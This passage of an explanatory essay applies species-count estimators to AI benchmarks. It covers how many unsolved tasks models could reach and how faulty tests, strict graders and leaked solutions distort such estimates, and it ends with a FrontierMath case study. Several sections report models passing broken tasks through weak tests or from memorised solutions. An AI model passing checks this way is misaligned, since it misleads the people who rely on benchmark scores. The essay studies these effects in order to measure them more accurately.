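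Real teams differ in strength, which can make Chao's formula overestimate how many solvable tasks remain. This would happen if all tasks were equally hard but one team was much better than the others. The effect is slight for Claude 2 and SWE-Llama, where Chao's formula gives 103 unsolved tasks and capture–recapture gives 100, but it could be larger for a group with one strong team and several weak ones. Specialisation is a more serious problem. If six teams each solved a separate group of tasks, there would be many singletons and hardly any doubletons, so the estimate would be high even if no solvable tasks remained.

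The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. If four of the 16 doubletons had one pass instead of two, f₁ would be 24 and f₂ would be 12. The teams would still have solved 120 tasks, but the estimate would be 20 instead of 10. In the original example, Chao and Colwell's 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 4 to 31 further tasks.

The interval covers the uncertainty in the lower bound, so the number of reachable tasks could exceed even 31. In *Estimating the Number of Classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) proved for a standard model of species counts that no method can guarantee a useful upper limit without further assumptions, because there may always be a great many species too rare to appear in the sample. Good had made the same point informally, saying that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound".

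The number of benchmark tasks that remain solvable can't exceed the number of unsolved tasks, but the recorded passes do little to lower that limit. If every team had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of the 80 unsolved tasks, six teams would be expected to produce about 0.5 passes in total. The record would look much the same as if all 80 tasks were impossible, even though all of them would be solvable by definition.

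### The jackknife

Another common formula, the first-order *jackknife*, uses only the singletons:

> reachable but unsolved tasks = f₁ × (m − 1) ÷ m

This gives 20 × 5/6, or about 17. It assumes that the number of reachable tasks still unsolved is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of teams. If six teams have missed a/6 of these tasks, for some number a, then five teams would have missed a/5. The difference is a/30, which is 3.3 tasks by the leave-one-out argument. So a is 100, and six teams have missed 100/6, or about 17.

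The jackknife requires this particular pattern of diminishing returns, which a benchmark has no general reason to follow, though it doesn't require all tasks to be equally hard. If the remaining tasks all had the same reasonable chance of being solved, new teams would use them up faster than the pattern allows and the estimate would be too high. If many were very hard, it would be too low. The jackknife can never predict more new tasks than there are singletons. Chao's formula can, and with six teams it does whenever f₁ is more than 2.4 times f₂. Like the other formulas, the jackknife treats the teams as independent and interchangeable. Six copies of the same run would produce no singletons, so both the jackknife and Chao's formula would predict that no more tasks could be solved.

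### How far ahead the estimates reach

The two methods give nearly the same forecasts for the near future, despite the gap between 10 and 17. Chao and Colwell give a formula for how many of the missing species further surveys would find, and the jackknife's 1 ÷ m pattern also implies a forecast. The table shows each method's forecast of how many of the 80 unsolved tasks further teams will solve.

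| Further teams | Chao | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| No limit | 10.4 | 16.7 |

Doubling the number of teams should add about 8 solved tasks by either method. The two estimates differ only when the forecast goes well beyond the data. Efron and Thisted found the same pattern when they estimated Shakespeare's vocabulary. All their methods agreed closely for a second body of work up to the size of the first, but beyond ten times that size, the word counts provided very little more information.

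Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given amount of further searching, two questions that people often confuse. One of his examples, like a benchmark, has a known list. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators knew how many people had died and needed to predict how many of them would be identified from the recovered remains. For a benchmark, a forecast such as "about 8 more tasks from six more teams" is better supported and easier to check than any claim about the total number of reachable tasks.

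Orlitsky and colleagues showed that n samples are enough to predict the number of new species in up to about log n times as many further samples, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A tenfold increase in data therefore extends the forecast's range only a little. The result leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give an exact limit for six teams. Their method modifies Good and Toulmin's sum, which becomes unreliable when the new sample is larger than the old one. For three times as many further samples, the original sum gives the number of species seen six times a weight of −729. Orlitsky and colleagues shrink these weights so that common species no longer dominate the estimate.

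The plain sum is a poor choice for a handful of teams, even when the forecast is for only twice as many. Each task that all six teams passed would lower the forecast by one, although such easy tasks give no information about the hard ones. Chao's formula and the jackknife avoid this by leaving those tasks out.

All of these forecasts assume that the future will resemble the past. Efron and Thisted warned that their estimate would fail if the newly found Shakespeare turned out to be business letters. AI forecasts can fail in the same way when a new model or a much better scaffold makes it possible to pass tasks that previously had no chance of being passed. An estimate based on today's six teams applies to six more teams of the same sort, but is little help in predicting what next year's models will do.

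Tasks can also depend on one another. Eriksson gives the extreme case of a forest whose animals all live in one cave, so an explorer finds either every species or none, and prediction is hopeless. His guarantees allow for dependence when each sampling occasion can reveal only a limited number of species, such as the 15 cards in a pack of trading cards. But a benchmark team might pass any number of the 200 tasks. If 30 unsolved tasks all require reading a diagram, a team that works out how to feed diagrams to its model may solve most of them at once, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier singletons.

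### An application to language models

Researchers have begun to use these estimators on language models for a different purpose, to estimate how much a model knows but hasn't yet said. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against reference sites such as Wikipedia, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used a damped version of Good and Toulmin's sum to estimate how many other theorems each model would name if they kept asking.

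The estimates sometimes changed which model looked better. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. More of GPT-4o's theorems were rare, which suggested that it could name more that had not yet appeared. Li and colleagues made similar estimates for diseases, for the medical keywords that models found when answering biomedical questions, and for the variety of their answers to open-ended prompts.

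Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions for theorems were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used, and the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the data. With about 600,000 requested theorems per model, the natural logarithm of the sample size is only about 13. They also observed that the estimates levelled off at around 80 times the data. However, the weights in the damped formula approach fixed values as the forecast lengthens, so the estimates must level off whether or not the models had run out of theorems.

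The things they counted also differ from benchmark tasks. A model that names a theorem once in 30,000 requests clearly has it in memory, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can prove or use it. The samples were repeated requests to one model with a fixed prompt, which are far more alike than the efforts of separate teams with their own tools and budgets. A literature search found no published study that applies these estimators to the tasks left unsolved by several elicitation teams, although a related attempt used repeated runs on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

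## How do defective tasks distort these estimates?

The unseen-species formulas assume that every recorded pass is genuine and that no defect has hidden a genuine pass. Defective tasks can break these assumptions, but the effect varies: some leave the estimates unchanged, some inflate them severalfold, and others lower them. The example of six teams and 200 tasks can show how large each effect is. Those teams solved 120 tasks, including 20 singletons and 16 doubletons, and Chao's formula estimated that about 10 of the 80 unsolved tasks were reachable.

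### Tasks that nobody can pass

Suppose someone adds 50 tasks to the benchmark that no team can pass, even by luck. The teams still solve the same 120 tasks, so f₁ and f₂ don't change, and Chao's estimate stays at about 10 and the jackknife at about 17. Only the figures that depend on the total number of tasks change. The share solved falls from 60% to 48%, and the number unsolved rises from 80 to 130.

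The error comes from reporting all the unsolved tasks as room for improvement. No system could solve any of the 50 new tasks, but at 48% it still looks as if a better system could double the score.

It is just as wrong to subtract 10 from the original 80 and call the other 70 impossible, because Chao's formula gives only a lower bound.

### Spurious passes

A solver has a small chance of passing many impossible tasks by guessing what the grader will accept. Suppose 30 tasks are impossible and each team has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. On average, six teams would produce about 7 spurious singletons and only 1 spurious doubleton, because two teams seldom guess right on the same task.

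Chao's formula squares the number of singletons, so these passes have a large effect on its estimate. If 10 of the 20 singletons are spurious, removing them lowers the estimate by three-quarters, to 5/6 × 100 ÷ 32, or about 3. The jackknife estimate only halves, because its formula doesn't square f₁.

| Tasks removed because all their passes were spurious | f₁ | f₂ | Chao | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
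| None | 20 | 16 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 singletons | 10 | 16 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 4 doubletons | 20 | 12 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| 10 singletons and 4 doubletons | 10 | 12 | 3.5 | 8.3 |

Removing spurious doubletons raises Chao's estimate, because the number of doubletons, f₂, is in the denominator. The estimate rises further if only one of a doubleton's two passes was spurious, since the task then becomes a singleton. An auditor who checks only the singletons will therefore tend to get an estimate that is too low.

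### False singletons in DNA surveys

Microbiologists have the same problem when they count species by sequencing DNA. A misread sequence can look like a new species, usually one that appeared only once. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) studied a sample of virus DNA from pig faeces. It contained 9,988 sequences and 8,833 apparent species, of which 8,025 appeared once (singletons) and 605 appeared twice (doubletons). From these counts, Chao's formula gives an estimate of 62,057 species in total.

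Their correction discards the observed number of singletons and estimates the true number from the species seen two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors:

> true singletons ≈ 2f₂² ÷ (3f₃) + 2f₂ × [f₂ ÷ (3f₃) − f₃ ÷ (4f₄)]

Chao's lower bound uses singletons and doubletons to estimate the number of species seen zero times. The first part uses doubletons and tripletons in the same way to give a minimum for the number of species seen once. The second part corrects part of the underestimate in that minimum. In the pig sample, f₂ was 605, f₃ was 129 and f₄ was 41, which gives an estimate of 2,831 singletons instead of 8,025. This lowers the estimated number of species from 62,057 to 10,261.

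Chiu and Chao also tested the correction on simulated samples in which each observation had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. The corrected count was generally close to the true number of singletons, but it was too low for small samples when some species were far more common than others. The simulations also showed that as a sample grows, the number of true singletons eventually falls because the same species turn up again, while the number of false ones keeps rising. A singleton count that keeps rising in a large sample can therefore be a sign of errors. This sign would be less clear in a benchmark, because lucky passes come from a fixed list of tasks and would eventually repeat.

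Other corrections give very different estimates. For the same pig sample, Chiu and Chao report 1,990 species from one existing method and 846,113 from another. Some software deletes every singleton. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that DADA2 removes singletons while DEBLUR, another common program, keeps them. Deleting them all would be useless for a benchmark, because both estimates would then be zero.

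Chiu and Chao's correction is also hard to use with only six teams, because it is meant for large samples and small changes in the counts can change the result substantially. If 12 tasks had three passes and 14 had four, the formula would give about 22 true singletons, so the observed 20 would look genuine. If 16 tasks had three passes and 12 had four, it would give about 11, and nearly half of the observed 20 would look spurious. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* adjusts the method because sparse data could produce a negative number of singletons. A benchmark team could more easily check the 20 singletons by reading the winning solutions.

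### Passes on broken tasks in real benchmarks

Spurious passes are common enough to affect these estimates. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, at least one of them from memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether all 31 are among the 82 tasks its reviewers found defective, but if they are, the model passed 38% of the defective tasks.

The best-scoring model on SWE-Bench Pro failed only about 144 tasks. The totals from OpenAI's agent-assisted review imply that it passed at least 26 tasks with faults other than weak tests. The engineers' review found about 180 such tasks, which raises that minimum to 36.

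These minimums assume that the model failed no sound tasks. If it failed 5% of the 531 tasks that the agents did not call broken in their review, or about 27 tasks, it would have passed at least 53 tasks with faults other than weak tests, instead of 26.

This arithmetic is limited, however, because a task with an overly strict test may also have a weak one, some labels may be wrong, and some of the passes may have been legitimate. A total for one model also doesn't show how many other systems passed the same tasks, so we can't use it to count the spurious singletons.

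Memorization may explain fewer of these passes than it does on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found much less evidence that models had seen the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in training, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Weak tests make hard tasks look easy

Spurious passes from weak tests are often shared by many systems, so they don't necessarily show up as singletons. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote tests for code that the existing ones had missed, then invented plausible but wrong patches that passed and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 leading systems (2,184 of 11,041).

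The rejected patches came from 251 tasks, an average of nearly nine per task. In django-10973, for example, 25 patches passed the original test but failed a new one. The task was to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text, and the new test supplied a password that wasn't text. A weak test like the original can give a task 25 passes it might not otherwise have had, and the formulas then treat the task as easy.

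Weak tests therefore tend to lower the estimate of how many more tasks AI systems could solve. In the 200-task example, suppose better tests showed that 6 of the 84 tasks with three or more passes had only one genuine pass each. Singletons would rise from 20 to 26, and Chao's estimate from about 10 to about 18.

It is unclear how many of the rejected patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were initially too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them before reporting the results. Even the rejection in django-10973 is debatable, because a developer could reasonably assume that a password is text.

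A patch can behave differently from the developer's fix without being wrong, which makes other audits hard to interpret too. For 26.8% of passing patches, an automated auditor in *SWE-Proof* (2026) found tests that the patch failed and the developer's fix passed. An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), confirmed that some passing patches were incorrect. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), that audit found that 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the developer's fix. Reviewers examined a sample of these differences and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

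### Curves that treat impossible tasks as very hard

Researchers who can run one model many times often fit a curve instead of counting singletons. They assume that each task has its own fixed success rate, describe how those rates vary across the benchmark, and use the result to predict pass@N for more runs. They commonly use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that under this model the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, so pass@N always approaches 100%.

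That is a serious problem if some tasks are impossible. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks in which 60 have a success rate of 0.3 and 40 can never be passed. The average success rate is 0.18 and the variance is 0.0216. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has α = 1.05 and β ≈ 4.78. Its prediction for the share of tasks still unsolved after N runs is a product of N fractions:

> β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

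The table compares this prediction with the truth, which is that each of the 60 possible tasks has a 0.7^N chance of remaining unsolved.

| Runs | Truly solved | Predicted by the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 58% | 69% |
| 30 | 60% | 87% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% |

The curve fits the first two runs exactly and is still close after five, so an early check would not reveal the problem. A beta distribution can't give 40 tasks a success rate of exactly zero. It spreads them over low positive rates instead, and any task with a positive rate is eventually solved if the runs continue.

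Assuming that every task has the average success rate of 0.18 would make the prediction even worse, because it implies that 86% of tasks would be solved after only 10 runs. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this assumption always gives too high a figure when success rates vary. They also prove that pass@N approaches 1 − π₀ as N grows, where π₀ is the share of tasks with no chance of success. In the example, π₀ is 0.4, so the limit is 60%.

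The repair is to give those tasks a separate class in the model. The beta distribution then describes only the other tasks:

> predicted pass@N = (1 − π₀) × pass@N for the tasks with some chance

In this example, repeated passes are enough to find π₀. On average, 18 tasks pass in any one run and 5.4 pass in both of any two runs, so a task that passed once has a 30% chance of passing again. A task that passed twice has the same chance of passing a third time. Because the chance doesn't rise, all the tasks that ever pass must have the same success rate of 0.3. It takes 60 such tasks to produce 18 passes per run, which leaves 40 in the zero class. Under the fitted beta distribution, the chance would rise to 39% after two passes.

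The bad fit would also be visible in the number of singletons, or tasks with exactly one pass. After 20 runs, the beta distribution predicts about 16 singletons, but the real average is 0.4 because nearly all the solvable tasks have passed several times by then. Chao's formula, applied to the average counts, would correctly estimate that almost no solvable tasks remained unsolved.

In real records, possible tasks with success rates close to zero look much like impossible ones. *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021) tested a model with a separate class of zeros on simulated data, and the model separated the two kinds of zero much better than chance. However, it had extra information about each case, and its starting assumptions about the size of the zero class were centred on the true value. In a benchmark, the zero class would also include sound tasks that present systems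 can't solve, so its size would not give the number of defective tasks.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that a beta distribution can still be useful when its assumptions hold. They had 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, and used a small part of the data to predict the rest more accurately than older methods did. They fitted the curve to the full counts of successes and failures, so their numbers for the example above would differ from the table's, but their curve would still rise towards 100%. They assume that every success rate is above 0 and below 1, and acknowledge that a beta distribution may not match a benchmark's real rates.

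Kazdan and colleagues would also waste many of their attempts on impossible tasks. To learn more about hard problems, they give each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, and an impossible task always has zero. In the 100-task example, the 60 possible tasks would need about 200 attempts in total to get one success each. Every later attempt would go to one of the 40 impossible tasks, which would be about 800 out of 1,000 attempts.

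### Strict graders make easy tasks look rare

Some graders reject most, but not all, correct solutions. In the task django-16667, a web form crashes when someone enters a very large year, month or day. The issue reports the crash but doesn't specify what the form should return instead, while the hidden test requires exactly `0-0-0`. Returning the values the user entered, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would be a sensible solution but would fail the test. The pass rate on such a task depends on how often systems happen to make the same choice as the original developer.

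Suppose the 200-task example includes 20 easy tasks that every team solves correctly, but whose graders accept only one correct solution in ten. On average, about 7 of these tasks would be singletons, 2 would be doubletons and 11 would be unsolved. If the graders were repaired, all six teams would pass all 20 tasks. The benchmark would then have about 13 singletons, 14 doubletons and 69 unsolved tasks, and Chao's estimate would fall from about 10 to about 5.

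The original estimate would be a reasonable forecast of recorded passes, because further teams would pass some of the 11 tasks by chance. But it would be misleading about ability, since the teams could already do the work.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) measured how strongly overly strict tests are associated with failure. They had two AI models read the issue and hidden tests for each SWE-bench Verified task and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models judged the tests too strict in 117 of the 500 tasks. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions passed each of these tasks, compared with 88% for the other tasks. Of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions passed, 85% had tests judged too strict.

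These tasks might also have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the disputed tests and regraded 2,186 old patches that had failed the tests for the new behaviour without breaking anything else. Of these, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also made the same change to tests that neither model had criticised, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case that the original test rightly covered.

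If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, because a loosened test can accept wrong patches. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the check was not fully independent.

However, strict tests don't always make a task look rarely solved. Both models criticised the tests for a few tasks that nearly every leading submission had passed. In some cases, the criticism was that the tests required an exact error message or a particular order in a list. Systems often make the same choice as the original developer, and then the defect has little effect on the counts.

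### Failures and leaks that teams share

A faulty grader can also break the assumption that teams succeed or fail independently, by rejecting every team's work on the same tasks. If a judging model marks every correct answer to 15 tasks as wrong, those tasks contribute nothing to f₁ or f₂. Once someone repairs the judge, the teams could gain 15 passes at once that the estimate did not reflect.

Leaked solutions cause different teams' systems to succeed on the same tasks. OpenAI tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the code word for word.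 Teams that use different models can therefore still draw on the same leaked material.

The effect of a leaked solution on Chao's estimate depends on how many teams remember it. If only one does, the leak adds a spurious singleton and raises the estimate. If exactly two teams pass 6 impossible tasks from memory, f₂ rises from 16 to 22 and the estimate falls from about 10 to about 8. If all six teams remember the solutions to 8 hard tasks that would otherwise have been singletons, f₁ falls from 20 to 12 and the estimate falls to about 4.

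Sharing a model can have an even larger effect. If the six teams form three pairs, and both teams in each pair use the same model and pass exactly the same tasks, a task that only one model can solve counts as a doubleton. Both estimates then fall to zero, as they would for six copies of one run.

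## What happened when the estimate was made for FrontierMath?

The closest real counterpart to the six-team example is an estimate made for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled the records of 127 runs to estimate how much of Tiers 1–3 the models of the time could solve. Eight months later, Epoch AI announced that 42% of all FrontierMath problems had contained errors.

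Lucky passes can inflate the number of singletons, but they should be rare on this benchmark. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, chosen so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

Memorization is harder to rule out, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI had full access to with its results on those held back. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the full-access problems and 42% of those held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the full-access problems and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

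### Repeated runs of one model

The best score on a single run of the 290 problems was 29%. Results on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N rises by the same number of percentage points each time N, the number of runs, doubles. If that held for FrontierMath, enough runs would solve every problem.

To test this, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times, with ten times its usual limit on how much text the model could process. It intended to use the model's high reasoning setting but used the medium one because of a software bug. This probably made little difference, since the two settings scored 27% and 25% under the usual limit. Epoch AI also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

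| Runs | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain in points | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

The gain in pass@N shrank by about one point each time the number of runs doubled. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain half a point from doubling to 64 runs and nothing after that, so Epoch AI guessed that its pass@N would level off below 50%. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. By the same rule, ChatGPT Agent would gain about 3, 2 and 1 points from its next three doublings, or 6 in all.

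### How Epoch AI reached 70%

Epoch AI then added every other run it had on file and sorted them all into six groups.

| Group | Runs | Problems solved | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from Epoch AI's public results | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

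Together the groups had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for problems that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve, bringing the total to 64%. It had no comparable series of runs for the other models, so it assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent and added another 6 points. That gave a cap of 70%, or 203 problems. Treating all these gains as separate pushed the cap upwards, because some problems were probably counted more than once.

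Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but cautiously assumed 10%. Subtracting that 10% and the 70% estimated to be within reach left 20% that were "likely out of reach for current models". By this estimate, the 125 unsolved problems consisted of 38 within reach, 29 with errors and 58 out of reach.

This subtraction works only if the models would never pass any of the faulty problems. If models had already passed some of them, fewer than 29 would remain to subtract, and more than 58 problems would be out of reach.

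The cap also depends heavily on how the gains are extrapolated. If each gain is assumed to be one point smaller than the last, the gains reach zero within a few doublings. But ChatGPT Agent's gains fit another simple rule equally well, in which each gain is about 83% of the one before. Under that rule, the remaining gains would total about 20 points instead of 6. For GPT-5, the same kind of rule fits less well and gives about 4 points instead of half a point. Repeating the estimate with these figures gives 57 + 4 + 20 + 20, or slightly more than 100%, so the estimate no longer sets a cap. Epoch AI called its own figure guesswork and acknowledged that GPT-5's pass@N might keep rising very slowly without limit.

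### The jackknife gives a lower figure

If each group counts as one team, the last column of the table adds up to 25 singletons. With six groups, the jackknife estimate is that 25 × 5/6, or about 21, more problems were reachable. Adding these to the 165 already solved gives about 186 problems (64%), 17 fewer than Epoch AI's cap.

Chao's formula also needs the number of doubletons, the problems solved by exactly two groups, but Epoch AI reports only that two or more groups solved 140 problems. With 25 singletons, 13 doubletons would give an estimate of about 20 further problems, close to the jackknife estimate. The estimate would reach the 38 that Epoch AI allowed for if there were only 7 doubletons, and would fall to about 5 if there were 50.

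Neither formula fits the groups well because they're so unequal. Leaving out one group loses about 4 problems on average, but the loss ranges from none for the miscellaneous experiments to 14 for ChatGPT Agent. It's also unclear what a seventh group would consist of, since the existing ones range in size from one run to 52.

ChatGPT Agent was also the only system with web search, and it accounts for 14 of the 25 singletons. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished. It says that none can be solved simply by looking up the answer, but some require adapting obscure results, which is easier with a search engine. These 14 problems may therefore be fairly easy with web search and nearly impossible without it, whereas the jackknife treats them as a sign that many more rarely solved problems remain. If a seventh group with web search had solved all 14 and nothing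 new, 11 singletons would be left and the estimate would fall from 21 to about 9.

But a search tool can also help models solve problems that no earlier run had solved. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later solved one such problem in Tier 4, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

Some groups also shared a model, which lowers the estimate. For example, o4-mini had its own group and appeared in the miscellaneous experiments. The shared models also weaken Epoch AI's argument that models have similar skills, which relied on two or more groups having solved 140 of the 165 problems.

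### The error estimate rises from 5% to 42%

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. They considered this error rate comparable to those of other well-known benchmarks. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI gave the original estimate as 7% and said these errors were either fatal ambiguities in the problem or faults in the answer key or checking script.

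Epoch AI found more faults as models improved. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, it found two problems whose errors had denied models credit for correct work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the repairs. One problem had an error in its grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI reran the stronger models on the corrected text, and only two solved it.

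Epoch AI also corrected one of the ten public example problems from Tiers 1–3. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as worded, but the wording wasn't what the author had intended.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released version 2 on 12 June, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the totals.

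| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final rate is more than four times the 10% that Epoch AI had considered cautious, and about eight times the rate found in the second reviews. The second reviewers were probably not careless, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution without solving the problem independently can easily miss the same subtle point the author missed.

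A solver can still pass some defective problems, so the 42% is not the share that were impossible. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all models scored higher on version 2, while their ranking stayed similar. This suggests that many of the errors had been blocking correct answers.

### The same models before and after the repair

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. The best scores have probably risen since then. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September 2026 on an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks.

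Fable 5 was a new model, so its scores don't show how much of the rise came from the repair. Measuring the repair's effect requires comparing the same model's scores on both versions. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't include such a comparison, but other pages provide the figures for a rough one.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on the old version of Tiers 1–3. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports 87.7% for the same model on version 2, plus or minus 1.9 points. That figure comes from LM Council, a site that collects scores from elsewhere. If both scores are right, the repair raised the model's score by about 35 points. Better models had raised the top score on the old version by about 23 points, from 29% to 52%, between October 2025 and the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 did no better than GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3.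 Most of the rise from 29% to 87% therefore seems to have come from correcting the problems.

Digital Applied also compares scores on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The repair alone could barely account for this increase. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems, and version 2 has 41. If the model had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would raise its score to 41%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and now solved them all, it would reach 29 of 41, or 71%. A perfect result on the corrected problems is unlikely, so differences in settings or ordinary variation between runs probably explain part of the increase. With so few problems, the margin on the new score is about 7 points either way.

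Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, rose from 48% (23 problems) to about 76% (31 problems) on Tier 4. The 12 corrections could more easily explain this increase. However, the system's earlier run had no limits on computing power, unlike other models' runs, so its two scores aren't fully comparable either.

Better models had also been solving more of Tier 4 before the audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved one new problem, bringing the number ever solved to 9 of 48. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the number had since risen to 13 and that GPT-5.2 Pro added another 4. After GPT-5.4, the total was 20.

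### How many of the unsolved problems were faulty?

Correcting the 2025 estimate would require knowing how many of the faulty problems were among the 125 that no model had solved. Epoch AI reports the number of problems corrected and removed in its changelogs, but it does not appear to have published how many of them were among the 125.

The totals barely limit how many of the 125 unsolved problems could have been faulty. At most ten of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 were public, so between 118 and 128 of them were among the 290 private problems. In principle, the models could have passed all of these or almost none. The table shows what different overlaps would mean for the unsolved problems, assuming that the faulty ones were impossible and that Epoch AI was right about 38 being within reach.

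| Faulty problems among the 125 unsolved | Sound problems left | Sound but beyond the models |
|---|---|---|
| 29 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 96 | 58 |
| 53 (same rate as the whole set) | 72 | 34 |
| 87 | 38 | 0 |
| 103 | 22 | the cap of 70% is too high |

GPT-5.5 Pro's scores suggest that the overlap was near the bottom of the table. The model failed about 138 of the 290 problems on the old version, but only about 35 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 on version 2. If it did equally well both times on the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, then at most about 35 of its failures on the old version were on those problems, and at least about 103 were on problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. Faulty problems would then account for at least about three-quarters of the model's failures on the old version, although they made up only about 43% of the set.

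The models of October 2025 were weaker, so they probably failed most of the same 103 problems. They may have passed a few over 127 runs, for instance by reading an ambiguous statement the way its author did. But if at least 88 of the 103 were both impossible and still unsolved in October 2025, no system could have reached 70% on the old version through correct work, however many runs it had. Most, and perhaps all, of the 58 problems that Epoch AI considered beyond the models would then have been faulty.

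This is a rough calculation that combines scores from two sources, which may have used different settings. If the score on version 2 were 5 points too high, for example, the figure of 103 would fall to about 89. Only a much larger error would bring it down to the 29 that Epoch AI had assumed.

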